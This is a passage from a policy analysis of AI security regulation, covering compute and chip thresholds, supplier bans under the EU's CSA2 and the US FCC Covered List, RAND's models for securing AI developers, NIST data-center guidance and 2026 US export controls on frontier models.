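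758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

This falls in RAND's middle tier. It is about a quarter of the EU's threshold and a fortieth of California's.

| Target | Time needed with 758 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOPs (start of RAND's Tier 2) | 4 days | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOPs (EU AI Act) | About a year | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs (SB-53 and RAND's Tier 1) | More than 10 years | 32,000 |

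The chip rule therefore applies long before a customer could train one of the largest models at a single site. If BIS wanted only to prevent that, it could have set the limit many times higher. A low limit makes more sense if officials expect customers to combine computing power from several providers, or if they also worry about what customers could do by running models, since someone who had stolen a frontier model would not need to train one.

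The limit also does not apply everywhere, and it is not the only control. National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover computing power inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it. Abroad, a 2023 rule can apply well below 12 million TPP. BIS now interprets it as requiring a license when a restricted company has more than 50% of a data center's computing power. If a site in Europe has 400 H100s and rents 250 of them to a Chinese company, the company gets only about 4 million TPP but 62.5% of the site's computing power, so the supplier would still have needed a license.

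It is also unclear whether different customers' chips should be added together. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests that they should. Katten advises data centers to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group. If eight unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from the same site, they would have 12.7 million TPP together and less than 1.6 million each. The supplier would need a license if the companies were counted together, but not if they were counted separately.

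### How thresholds go wrong

Training methods improve, so the same number of FLOPs produces a better model each year. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. In a little over three and a half years, a customer with 758 H100s could train it in 90 days.

Whether the government should then lower the threshold depends on which danger it wants to prevent. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the danger is losing a lead over a rival, the threshold should usually rise, because the leaders will be using far more computation by then and old models will matter less. A government worried about both may need two thresholds that move in opposite directions.

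Electrical limits drift for a similar reason, because newer chips provide more TPP per megawatt. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a megawatt of H100s provides about 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips provides about 2.6 million TPP. If each rack needs 130 kilowatts, a megawatt of B200s provides about 20 million.

Small models can also outperform larger ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have stayed below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. These models improve when they have more time to reason, but a count of training FLOPs excludes the computation they use to do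 so. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

Even the amount of compute a developer has used can be disputed. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for the main training run, 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and another 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ with the artificial data and 9.5 × 10²⁵ without it. The EU AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate such data. SB-53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention artificial data, so this developer could plausibly claim to be below California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several similar questions, such as whether to count a failed run twice after the developer restarts it from a checkpoint.

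Companies could still split their computing power to stay under the chip rule's limit, despite its definition of linked sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, giving it about 11 million TPP at each, just under the limit, and 33 million in total. Using them all for one training run would require connecting them, which might make them linked sites. But the company could run a smaller project at each provider, or serve customers from all three, with no link for BIS to find.

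Thresholds also mean that a tiny change can bring a large new burden. Suppose Tier 1 starts at 10²⁶ FLOPs and costs a developer $50 million more to comply with than Tier 2. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOPs could cut it by 6%, end up with a slightly weaker model and save the $50 million. The model would be almost as attractive to a spy but less well defended. Phasing in the duties would reduce this incentive. For example, developers could start reporting at 10²⁵ FLOPs, add yearly audits at 3 × 10²⁵ and undergo government attack tests at 10²⁶. More steps mean more rules to follow, but developers would gain less by staying just below any one of them.

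A threshold can also be a ratio, which adjusts automatically as the industry grows. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), a license to sell certain advanced chips to China requires that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. This might preserve an American lead, but it doesn't limit what China could do with the chips it receives.

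### When companies rate themselves

Governments could avoid choosing a number by letting companies decide which of their assets are critical. The North American grid's security standards worked this way after they became mandatory. Each company used its own method to identify critical assets. Most of the cybersecurity requirements applied only to the computer systems those assets depended on, so a company that identified none could avoid most of the work.

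NERC, the body that runs the grid's standards, surveyed companies about the second half of 2008. Electricity Forum's *NERC alerts grid owners to cyber security responsibilities* reports that only 31% had identified a critical asset, and 23% a critical cyber asset. Assante (2009), NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about the results in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Assante was most worried that only 29% of companies that owned or operated power plants, and less than 63% of transmission line owners, had identified a critical asset, according to the letter as quoted in eWeek's *Before Grid Hack Reports, NERC Advises Industry on Cyber Assets*.

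These percentages don't show how much of the grid was missing. FERC (2009), the federal energy regulator, cautioned that the survey gave small companies the same weight as large ones. Suppose 71 companies each own 50 megawatts of generating capacity and 29 each own 2,000 megawatts. If only the 29 large companies name a critical asset, the survey result is 29%, but those companies own 94% of the capacity. FERC still considered the problem serious.

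NERC (2011) later acknowledged that the survey had not been detailed enough to show how companies chose their critical assets. It still concluded that the industry needed a new way of identifying them, and proposed fixed criteria, including one that covered power plants of at least 1,500 megawatts. FERC then asked NERC to explain fully how it had arrived at 1,500 megawatts and what percentage of generating capacity the criterion would cover. Any government that proposes a threshold in FLOPs or megawatts should be able to answer the same two questions.

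AI developers would have a similar reason to rate themselves as harmless, since a lower tier means less work. Under RAND's tiers they would also report their own FLOPs, which is a milder form of self-rating. A FLOP count is much easier to check than a company's opinion that its model isn't critical, because an inspector can compare the count with the developer's chips, electricity bills and cloud invoices.

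### Regulating firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would deal with many of these problems by regulating each large developer as a whole, as the United States often does with banks and insurers. Their Carnegie Endowment paper offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration.

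They compare AI developers with banks because failures inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can reasonably approve drugs one at a time. AI systems keep changing after release, and a weakness in a developer's security can affect all its models at once.

The proposal is particularly well suited to countering foreign espionage. A spy may be after the know-how behind a model, or may recruit an employee who works on several projects. Neither threat depends on whether a particular model took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would not have to revise the threshold as often. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups from the rules.

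Sparing start-ups is also the main weakness of a spending threshold. A company that spends $200 million could find a much cheaper way to train a frontier model, or could copy another company's abilities through mass querying. A foreign state could then steal the result from a developer that the law did not cover. The threshold also would not automatically cover a cloud company that stores someone else's weights. Companies could argue over what counts as AI research, as they could over what counts as a training FLOP, although accountants and tax officials have more practice with the first kind of dispute.

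Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, but the result depends heavily on whether they join them with "and" or "or". SB-53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and also have annual revenue above $500 million. California would therefore not require a start-up that used investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, before it had any customers, to publish a security framework, even though its weights might be as valuable to a spy as those of a much larger rival. A law that used "or" would cover the start-up from the beginning, but it would also cover large companies that had never trained such a model, many of which could have nothing worth stealing. Replacing the revenue test with Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of spending on AI research would avoid most of that problem.

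## Choosing between countries, suppliers and product types

Thresholds suit rules about how well a firm protects itself. Supply rules, which restrict what a firm may buy, need a different test because even a part that costs a few dollars can give a foreign state access to the firm's systems. Governments usually apply these rules to a country, a named supplier or a type of product.

A rule against a country blocks harmless firms based there. Naming a supplier is more precise, but the supplier can sell under a new name or put its chips inside another company's product. A supplier can't avoid a rule against all foreign-made products of a certain type by changing its name, but the rule also blocks products from allies.

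Suppose 200 companies make cooling controllers for data centers, each in its home country, and 15 of them would help a hostile state sabotage their customers. Forty of the companies are in the hostile state, including ten dangerous ones. Another 130 are in other foreign countries, including four dangerous ones, and the remaining 30 are domestic, including one dangerous one. The government has evidence against only six companies, all in the hostile state.

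| What the rule blocks | Dangerous suppliers stopped | Harmless suppliers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The six named suppliers | 6 | 0 |
| Every supplier in the hostile state | 10 | 30 |
| All foreign-made controllers | 14 | 156 |

If losing a harmless supplier costs buyers $10 million in higher prices, moving from the named list to the country rule costs $300 million and stops four more dangerous suppliers. That is worthwhile if each of the four would otherwise do more than $75 million of harm. Blocking all foreign-made controllers costs another $1,260 million and stops four more, so it is worthwhile only if each of those would do more than $315 million of harm. If two of the six named companies return under new names, the list stops only four. The country rule then stops six more suppliers than the list does, and is worthwhile if each would do more than $50 million of harm.

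Officials can't do this calculation exactly, because nobody knows how many suppliers of a real product are dangerous. It still suggests that a list of named suppliers is enough when intelligence is good and suppliers can't easily disguise themselves. Blocking all foreign makers is worth considering only when one bad part could do enormous harm, and it would still miss dangerous domestic ones.

### The EU's four steps

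The European Union tried to start with countries. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which relies mainly on voluntary certification of products. The proposal, known as CSA2, keeps certification and adds binding rules on suppliers, partly because the voluntary 5G toolbox had produced such uneven results. An analysis on Mondaq describes how the January 2026 version would have worked:

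1. **Joint risk assessment.** EU bodies and governments would study one supply chain together. They would identify its key assets, the likely attackers, the weaknesses and the possible defenses.
2. **Country designation.** If the study suggested that a non-EU country posed a "serious and structural" risk, the Commission would assess that country separately and could designate it as a cybersecurity concern.
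3. **Supplier list.** The Commission would look for suppliers based in the designated country, or controlled by its government, companies or citizens. It could then list them as high-risk.
4. **Ban or phase-out.** The EU could forbid companies covered by the NIS 2 directive to use a listed supplier's parts in key assets, and could order them to remove parts already in use.

Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) adds that the Commission or at least three member states together could request the joint assessment. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove listed suppliers' parts from their key assets. Listed suppliers would also lose access to some EU funding, to security certificates and to public contracts for key assets, according to the consultancy H/Advisors (2026).

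NIS 2 covers most large data-center operators, so an assessment of data-center equipment could lead to a ban in their facilities too, though the ban might not apply to a developer's private training site.

The country step depended on what the Commission calls non-technical risk. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that this includes the likelihood of a foreign state influencing a supplier to disrupt a service or hide weaknesses in a product. Countries were judged partly on whether they had "democratic controls". A supplier could therefore pass every security test and still be listed because of its owner.

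The Mondaq analysis argues that such different treatment of equally secure products is hard to justify on security grounds alone. This is only partly convincing, because a test examines a product as delivered, while a supplier under orders from its government could send a harmful software update a year later. A supplier's ownership provides some evidence about that risk that laboratory tests can't.

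Ownership is also a crude guide. The Commission's definition covers suppliers controlled by a national of a designated country, so it could apply to a start-up in Munich whose Chinese founder had lived in Germany for thirty years. A supplier could ask for an exemption by showing that it would take effective steps to prevent foreign influence. But the Commission would have wide discretion, and according to the Mondaq analysis, the draft does not define "effective" well enough. For example, a supplier that offered to let a European company control all its software updates could not be sure that this would be enough.

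Companies outside China also worried about how broad the country test was. The trade group CCIA Europe (2026) objected that the proposal defined high-risk countries too broadly, and H/Advisors warned that the EU could later apply it to more states.

### Why the country label disappeared

EU governments had doubts about the plan long before they changed it. In May, the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) recorded their questions about how the EU would identify key assets and high-risk suppliers. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers to examine the legal basis. The Commission had based the plan on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, arguing that differing national rules left some countries more vulnerable and that incidents often spread across borders.

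Governments also wanted more control over the decisions. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports that Spain insisted on a role for member states in defining supply-chain risks, while Estonia wanted them to have a role in identifying countries of concern. *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (Tar, July 2026) described wider resistance, including to emergency measures.

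China objected throughout, and at a World Trade Organization meeting in June it asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries of concern, non-technical risks and high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its report is good evidence of Beijing's position but weak evidence on whether the law breaks trade rules.

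In late November, Politico reported that EU governments had dropped country designation because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) and Le Monde Informatique repeat this account and credit Politico, so they don't confirm it independently. Neither cites a published Council text. Clubic suggests that Europe's dependence on Chinese equipment in telecoms, energy and transport may also have influenced the decision. Given the earlier disputes over national control, fear of retaliation was probably not the only reason.

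The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence. But a draft report from the Parliament's own industry committee would make a similar change, targeting individual high-risk suppliers instead of countries of origin, according to pv magazine (2026), a solar-industry publication that saw the draft. The Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final law. In July, the law firm Jones Day said a political agreement was possible by the end of the year.

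The EU's retreat is only partial. Kitson reports that the EU would keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment, and that its sector assessments would still consider risks from non-EU countries. The main difference is that officials would have to examine suppliers from a designated country one by one, rather than automatically treating them as candidates for exclusion.

Investigating suppliers one by one could take much longer than designating a whole country. If a country had 40 relevant suppliers, one designation under the January plan would have put all of them at risk of listing. A team that could investigate eight suppliers a year would need five years to examine them all, and a supplier could set up a new company in a few weeks. The harmless firms among the 40 would benefit from being investigated individually.

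Without designated countries, lawmakers also need a new definition of a high-risk supplier, because the January proposal defined one by its ties to a country of concern. They could base it on whether a foreign state can pressure the company. Beijing may still retaliate if most of the companies that meet this definition are Chinese, since it objected to the supplier rules as well as the country label.

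### How the US Covered List works

The United States began with named suppliers and then moved to whole types of product. The Federal Communications Commission maintains the Covered List but doesn't judge the threats itself. White & Case's *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots* explains that the security finding must come from one of four places:

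- a group of executive agencies with national security expertise
- a single security agency, such as the FBI or the National Security Agency
- the Commerce Department, under its rules on technology supply chains
- Congress, by passing a law

The FCC then updates the list, usually on the next business day, without reopening the question, according to *Tip of the Spear*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026).

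A listing stops the FCC from authorizing new models. Most electronic devices need this authorization because their circuits give off radio energy, even if they have no antenna, which is how a telecoms regulator came to control the sale of solar inverters. Companies can generally keep selling models that the FCC approved before the listing, and customers can keep using them. In October 2025, the FCC gave itself the power to stop further imports and sales of these older models, and in June 2026 it used that power against some equipment that was on the list by 2024.

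A company named on the list faces further limits. For example, it can't run a laboratory that tests equipment for the FCC, and telecoms companies can't use federal subsidies to buy its listed equipment. These limits don't apply to a company just because it makes a listed type of product abroad.

| Date | Main additions to the Covered List | Target |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | Named suppliers |
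| 2022 to 2024 | Kaspersky software and the services of four carriers, including China Telecom's US company | Named suppliers |
| December 2025 | All foreign-made drones and critical drone components; equipment from DJI and Autel | Product type and named suppliers |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Product type |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made connected inverters and certain mobile robots; one more telecoms carrier | Product types and a named supplier |

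The drone listing was the first to cover a whole industry by place of production. The router listing covers only devices meant mainly for homes, so an operator can still install foreign-made industrial routers in an AI data center, provided that no other rule blocks them. Goel and colleagues list data-center equipment as a possible future target and mention Reuters' reporting that the government was considering optical transceivers.

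The July listings can count an inverter or robot as foreign-made even if it is built in the United States. They use the same test that the government applies when it gives preference to American goods. A company must manufacture the product in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total cost of components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. An inverter built in Ohio from $1,000 of components, $600 of them American, is therefore foreign-made. With $700 of American components, it would pass until the end of 2028 and then fail.

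The test ignores who owns the factory. The ban covers an American company that builds inverters in Japan, while a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could avoid it by buying enough American components. If officials mainly fear that Beijing could order a company to misuse its remote access, the test gives the wrong result in both cases.

### Following a supplier into other products

A named supplier can avoid a ban by putting its technology inside someone else's product. The FCC has extended its rules to stop this. In October 2025 it began to refuse authorization to devices that contained radio transmitter modules from companies named on the list. A rule it adopted in July 2026 extends this refusal to devices with any "logic-bearing" component, such as a processor, whose maker could not get authorization for the same kind of device itself. The rule applies regardless of who assembled the device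 or where.

The rule took effect on October 13, 2026. Nine days later, the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

Honest companies may struggle to comply because the Covered List automatically includes the subsidiaries and affiliates of named companies, but no complete public list of those firms exists. Huawei filed a list of its subsidiaries with the FCC in 2023 that omitted HiSilicon, and has never updated it. A maker of data-center switches would have to trace the ownership of every chip supplier on its own, and a small company might buy a prohibited chip without knowing it.

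For the drone makers DJI and Autel, the listing extends to any company that has a joint venture with them or shares or licenses technology with them. That makes evasion harder, but it can also catch harmless companies, as country rules do on a larger scale, because a single license agreement can put a partner on the list.

The component rule doesn't apply to every foreign-made chip. A processor from a Japanese company that also makes home routers is still allowed unless the list names that company. The FCC therefore applies a broad rule to some finished products and a narrower one to the parts inside all of them.

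### Approval in return for American factories

Foreign manufacturers can apply for a conditional approval, which exempts their product from a listing. For inverters, the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security reviews the application, considering security risks, supply chain resilience and the applicant's "commitment to establishing trusted manufacturing capacity in ...".

Much of the application deals with security. The company must disclose its owners, the nationalities of its board members, the origin of every component and who wrote the software. It must also explain why it doesn't already make the product in the United States and submit a plan to start or expand production there, including its planned investments over the next one to five years. Officials then expect progress reports every quarter.

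Suppose a Korean company makes a very secure inverter but doesn't want to build a factory in America. It could answer every question about its ownership and software perfectly and still be rejected. A less secure competitor with a large investment plan might do better, although officials could reject it on security grounds. Goel and colleagues fairly describe the FCC's role in this process as the "tip of the spear" for "security-driven industrial policy".

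Supporters of the policy can reply that domestic production is itself a form of security. The July finding on inverters cited both a cybersecurity risk and a supply-chain vulnerability that could disrupt the economy. A war or an export ban could cut off supplies from a friendly country as well as a hostile one, so a factory in Ohio has some security value even if its inverters are no harder to hack than Korean ones. But this argument applies to almost any import the economy needs, so it can't by itself explain why officials chose inverters or why the ban doesn't cover foreign inverters that have no remote connection.

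### The inverters that stopped being foreign

The FCC (2026) changed the inverter listing after 23 days, on August 20, 2026, in response to a new finding from the Department of War. Two of the changes concerned what an attacker could do with an inverter.

The original definition named Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth and "similar" connections. The new one adds wired connections such as Ethernet, and covers inverters that can accept a communication module, even if they are sold without one. Without the second change, a manufacturer might have avoided the definition by selling the inverter and the module separately.

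The listing now covers only inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can sometimes send power to it. The Department of War reasoned that a fault in any other inverter would have local effects, which people on site can generally manage. This makes sense for protecting the grid, but it is less helpful for a data center, where a local power failure can be the harm the operator fears. An inverter in a backup power system that can't feed the grid would fall outside the listing, even if a foreign company could switch it off remotely.

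With the third change, the FCC removed foreign-produced inverters from the list if they qualify for a federal tax credit for making energy equipment in the United States. The Department of War had found that these inverters pose no unacceptable risk. It reasoned that Congress and the president had already decided to treat them as domestic, which has little to do with how the inverters work.

An inverter from the Ohio factory with half its components from South Korea would have been an unacceptable security risk on July 28. If it qualified for the credit, it became acceptable on August 20, although its hardware and software were the same.

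As a security condition, the credit excludes any product that includes material assistance from a "prohibited foreign entity", a tax-law category based on a company's foreign ties. Basing the exemption on the credit may therefore have made the rule more accurate, since it spares some products with Korean or German parts but not those with prohibited Chinese assistance. But the government could have exempted all inverters free of such assistance, including those made in Korea or Germany. It exempted only those that earn a credit for American production, so the criterion appears to mix security with support for domestic industry.

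The rule is hard to evaluate because it aims both to stop sabotage and to create factories. It can look successful by the number of factories created while failing to keep dangerous inverters off the grid, or the reverse.

### What speed costs

U.S. agencies sent the FCC their finding on inverters on July 27, and the FCC listed inverters the next day. The European Commission published CSA2 on January 20, and it is still not law more than ten months later. Speed matters because a listing usually exempts models that already have approval. If the FCC announced a ban six months in advance, a supplier that won approval for two new models a month could bring 12 more to market before the ban began.

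The FCC quickly blocks new models but leaves installed equipment alone, while the EU would eventually force companies to remove installed equipment. In the first few years, a country that already has many dangerous inverters would gain little from the FCC's approach, while one about to build a thousand data centers would gain much more.

The FCC can move so fast partly because it does not have to ask for public comments before it adds a product. Commenters might have noticed the missing wired connections and the conflict with the tax credit before July 28. Asking for comments would not necessarily have exposed secrets, because companies can comment on a definition without seeing the intelligence behind it.

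Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from later decisions. In October 2026 the FCC let Intel make certain hardware changes to robots in its factories for one year, but kept even the nature of the changes confidential. Another chipmaker with the same problem can't tell whether it would get the same permission.

Challenging a listing in court is slow. An FCC bureau announces changes to the list, and the agency has argued that companies must ask the full commission to review a bureau's decision before they can go to court. The commission generally won't hear arguments that the bureau had no chance to consider. If a company spent six months with the bureau and six with the commission, it would wait a year before a judge looked at its case. Courts can still correct the agency, as the Hikvision ruling showed, but a small manufacturer could run out of money before that happens.

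### Cost, retaliation and trade law

The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026) cites an estimate that the FCC's recent restrictions based on where products are made will cost American companies and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years. The project and the estimate, which covers only costs, both come from CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the restrictions.

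If a major attack through foreign equipment would do $44 billion of damage, the restrictions would justify that cost by lowering the annual chance of such an attack by at least two percentage points. But officials should also compare them with a narrower rule. If a rule against suppliers tied to hostile states cost $200 million a year and lowered the chance by 1.8 points, extending it to all foreign producers would cost another $680 million a year and prevent only $88 million of expected damage. CCIA's argument that a targeted approach could achieve the same security for a fraction of the cost depends on figures like these, which nobody has measured.

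Removing old equipment costs much more than blocking new models. GSMA, which represents mobile operators, estimates that removing high-risk suppliers' equipment from Europe's mobile, fixed and transport networks would cost €30 billion to €40 billion, or roughly €70 to €90 for each EU resident. It also expects equipment prices to rise by about a quarter as fewer suppliers compete. GSMA has a reason to estimate high because its members would pay much of this cost, but its warning about competition is sensible. If a ban leaves only two suppliers, a flaw in either one's software could affect half the market.

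Rules that target a country probably carry the greatest risk of retaliation, because they insult its government as well as hurting its companies. China's apparent success in Brussels may encourage it to threaten other governments. A rule against all foreign-made products avoids singling out China, but it gives allies a reason to retaliate too. Japan and Mexico might accept a ban on Huawei but resent one on their own routers.

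Trade law creates a similar dilemma. WTO rules generally forbid a country to favor one trading partner over another or domestic goods over imports. Restricting products by country raises the first problem, and the American definition of "foreign-made" raises the second. Governments can invoke an exception for essential security interests, but this is easier to defend when they have a specific finding about a supplier than when their rule treats a product as safe because its maker qualifies for a tax credit.

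### Combining the tests

A rule can combine two tests, such as country of origin and remote access, and cover only equipment that meets both. In the earlier example of 40 cooling controller makers in the hostile state, suppose that 24 sell controllers with remote access, including nine of the ten dangerous companies. Banning only remotely connected controllers from that state would block nine dangerous suppliers and 15 harmless ones, whereas the full country rule would block all 30 harmless ones. Harmless companies could also return to the market by removing the remote connection, which wouldn't help them under a rule based on nationality alone.

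The White House's August 2026 emergency order on the power grid combines tests in this way. It concerns grid equipment with foreign links. Unlike the FCC's inverter listing, it can apply to backup generators and equipment already in place.

Before ordering a removal, the Secretary of Energy must consider the supply of replacements. Suppose a data center has 40 backup generators with suspect foreign controllers and can get two replacements a month. Disconnecting all 40 at once would leave it without full backup power for 20 months. If the monthly chance of a grid failure is 3% and the monthly chance of sabotage is 0.1%, replacing the generators gradually would be safer unless sabotage would do more than about 30 times as much damage as an ordinary grid failure without backup.

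An ordinary grid failure usually affects one region, while a foreign state could disable the same model of controller at a hundred sites on the same day, and could wait for a day when the grid was already down. The secretary would therefore need to know how many other sites use that model, and no single operator has that information.

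## Choosing the legal instrument

The August grid order lets the energy secretary force operators to disconnect equipment, but few security problems need a power that strong. A government can compel a firm to give information, submit to tests, fix the flaws those tests reveal, or stop an activity. A law can require one of these and leave the rest to the firm. For example, it could make a developer report every theft of model weights but let it choose its own security measures.

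### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues designed four models for improving security at AI developers.

- Government-enforced standards would need a new law. An institute in the Commerce Department would write security requirements for developers of high-risk models, inspect the developers and arrange test attacks on their systems.
- Authorization for federal use would need no new law. The White House budget office would write a policy, and procurement officials would turn it into a contract clause. Developers that wanted to sell to federal agencies would hire an accredited assessor to check their security, and would have to renew the authorization every two years or so.
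- Industry certification would come from a voluntary consortium of developers, and members would have to accept its rulings.
- Self-regulation with government help would impose no common standard. Agencies would share intelligence, test developers' systems by agreement and help to vet staff.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
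| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments, and they are not entirely consistent, since a later comparison in the same study describes the burden of industry certification as moderate. The ratings for security and compliance match in every row, probably because both depend heavily on how many developers take part.

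Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of losing their weights this year, and that a strict standard would cut this to 2% and a lenient one to 5%. If a law imposed the strict standard on all five, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 41% to just under 10%. Under federal authorization, if only three developers wanted federal business enough to meet the strict standard, the chance would be 24%. Under an industry scheme with the lenient standard, it would be 23% if all five joined and 31% if only three did. RAND's order for the two middle models could be wrong if an industry scheme attracted nearly every developer.

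Strict security requirements also discourage firms from taking federal work. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the level of security that was best for society left the developer $94 million worse off. The developer would accept that level as a condition of federal work only if the work brought in more than $94 million in profit.

The high rating for government enforcement assumes a capable regulator. RAND's institute would grow out of the Commerce Department's AI testing center. According to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé, the center has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Mitch and colleagues also warn that developers may do no more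 than a government standard requires. They think an industry scheme could win more genuine commitment because its members would write the rules.

### What each model could compel

| Model | Give information | Submit to tests | Fix problems | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Yes, including serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes, including government attack tests | Yes, within 30 days for critical failures | Yes, including the training of a frontier model |
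| Authorization for federal use | Only from developers that want federal work | Yes, by an outside assessor | Yes, to keep the authorization | Only work for federal agencies |
| Industry certification | Only from members | Yes, by an outside auditor | Yes, to keep the certificate | No |
| Self-regulation with government help | No | No | No | No |

The power to stop training matters because a spy can steal a model before its developer releases it. If the developer's security failed during a training run, the institute could order the developer to stop training until it had fixed the problem. A federal procurement office could only refuse to buy the finished model, and an industry consortium could only withdraw a certificate and publish the reason.

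Withdrawing a firm's license or government work has more force when the firm can't manage without it. A nuclear plant can't operate without its license, so the threat of losing it works like a ban. A defense contractor can give up classified work and sell to other customers. Most AI developers are closer to the contractor, since they have plenty of customers outside government.

### How NIST's advice becomes an obligation

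Voluntary guidance can become binding without a new law, and NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), may eventually do so. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, to identify threats that are new or different. These include mass querying and, when training spans several sites, interception of the traffic between them.

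The draft recommends checking every user and device continuously, closely monitoring the gateway through which requests reach a model, and having a person approve critical steps such as putting a model into production. It covers only the systems that control access, manage the machines, run the models and store the data. Guo and Tomlinson discuss insiders and tampered hardware as threats to those systems, but they leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, staff and the wider supply chain to a related project. An operator could therefore follow the whole draft and still have a cooling system that a foreign supplier could switch off.

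NIST guidance usually becomes binding when another body's rules or contracts require it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* gives two examples. Federal procurement rules and FedRAMP require contractors to use SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security measures, and some government purchases require SP 800-161, which covers supply chains. A firm that ignores guidance included in its contract breaches the contract, even though NIST itself did not order the firm to follow it.

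Congress or a regulator could take the same shortcut. RAND's government-enforced model would base its requirements on NIST standards once they exist. IAPS argues that a data-center standard would let governments set conditions for purchases and exports, and would help companies prove their security to insurers, investors and customers. If insurers charged more for sites that didn't meet the standard, even companies that never sell to the government would have a reason to meet it.

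Wording that is harmless in guidance can cause trouble in a contract. According to the draft, data centers "must strive to detect and mitigate" the mass querying of models. That works as advice, but a contractor would need to know how much effort is enough. The draft also describes security as a responsibility that operators share with their customers and with model owners, but it mostly covers operators. If an agency copied it into a contract unchanged, an operator might be responsible for a customer's mistakes. NIST accepted comments until September 25, and companies that expected the guidance to stay voluntary had less reason to send any.

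### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

A second voluntary scheme covers the most capable US models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design it within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models it covered. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models.

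Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company that can't reliably identify its foreign users has to block everyone.

The legal basis was doubtful. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even within the United States. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a "strained fit" for the case. A model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department's own position is that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. The department could more easily have relied on a specific control on model weights, but that control was part of the abandoned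 AI Diffusion Rule.

OpenAI followed on June 26, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release and added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8.

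### Is this licensing?

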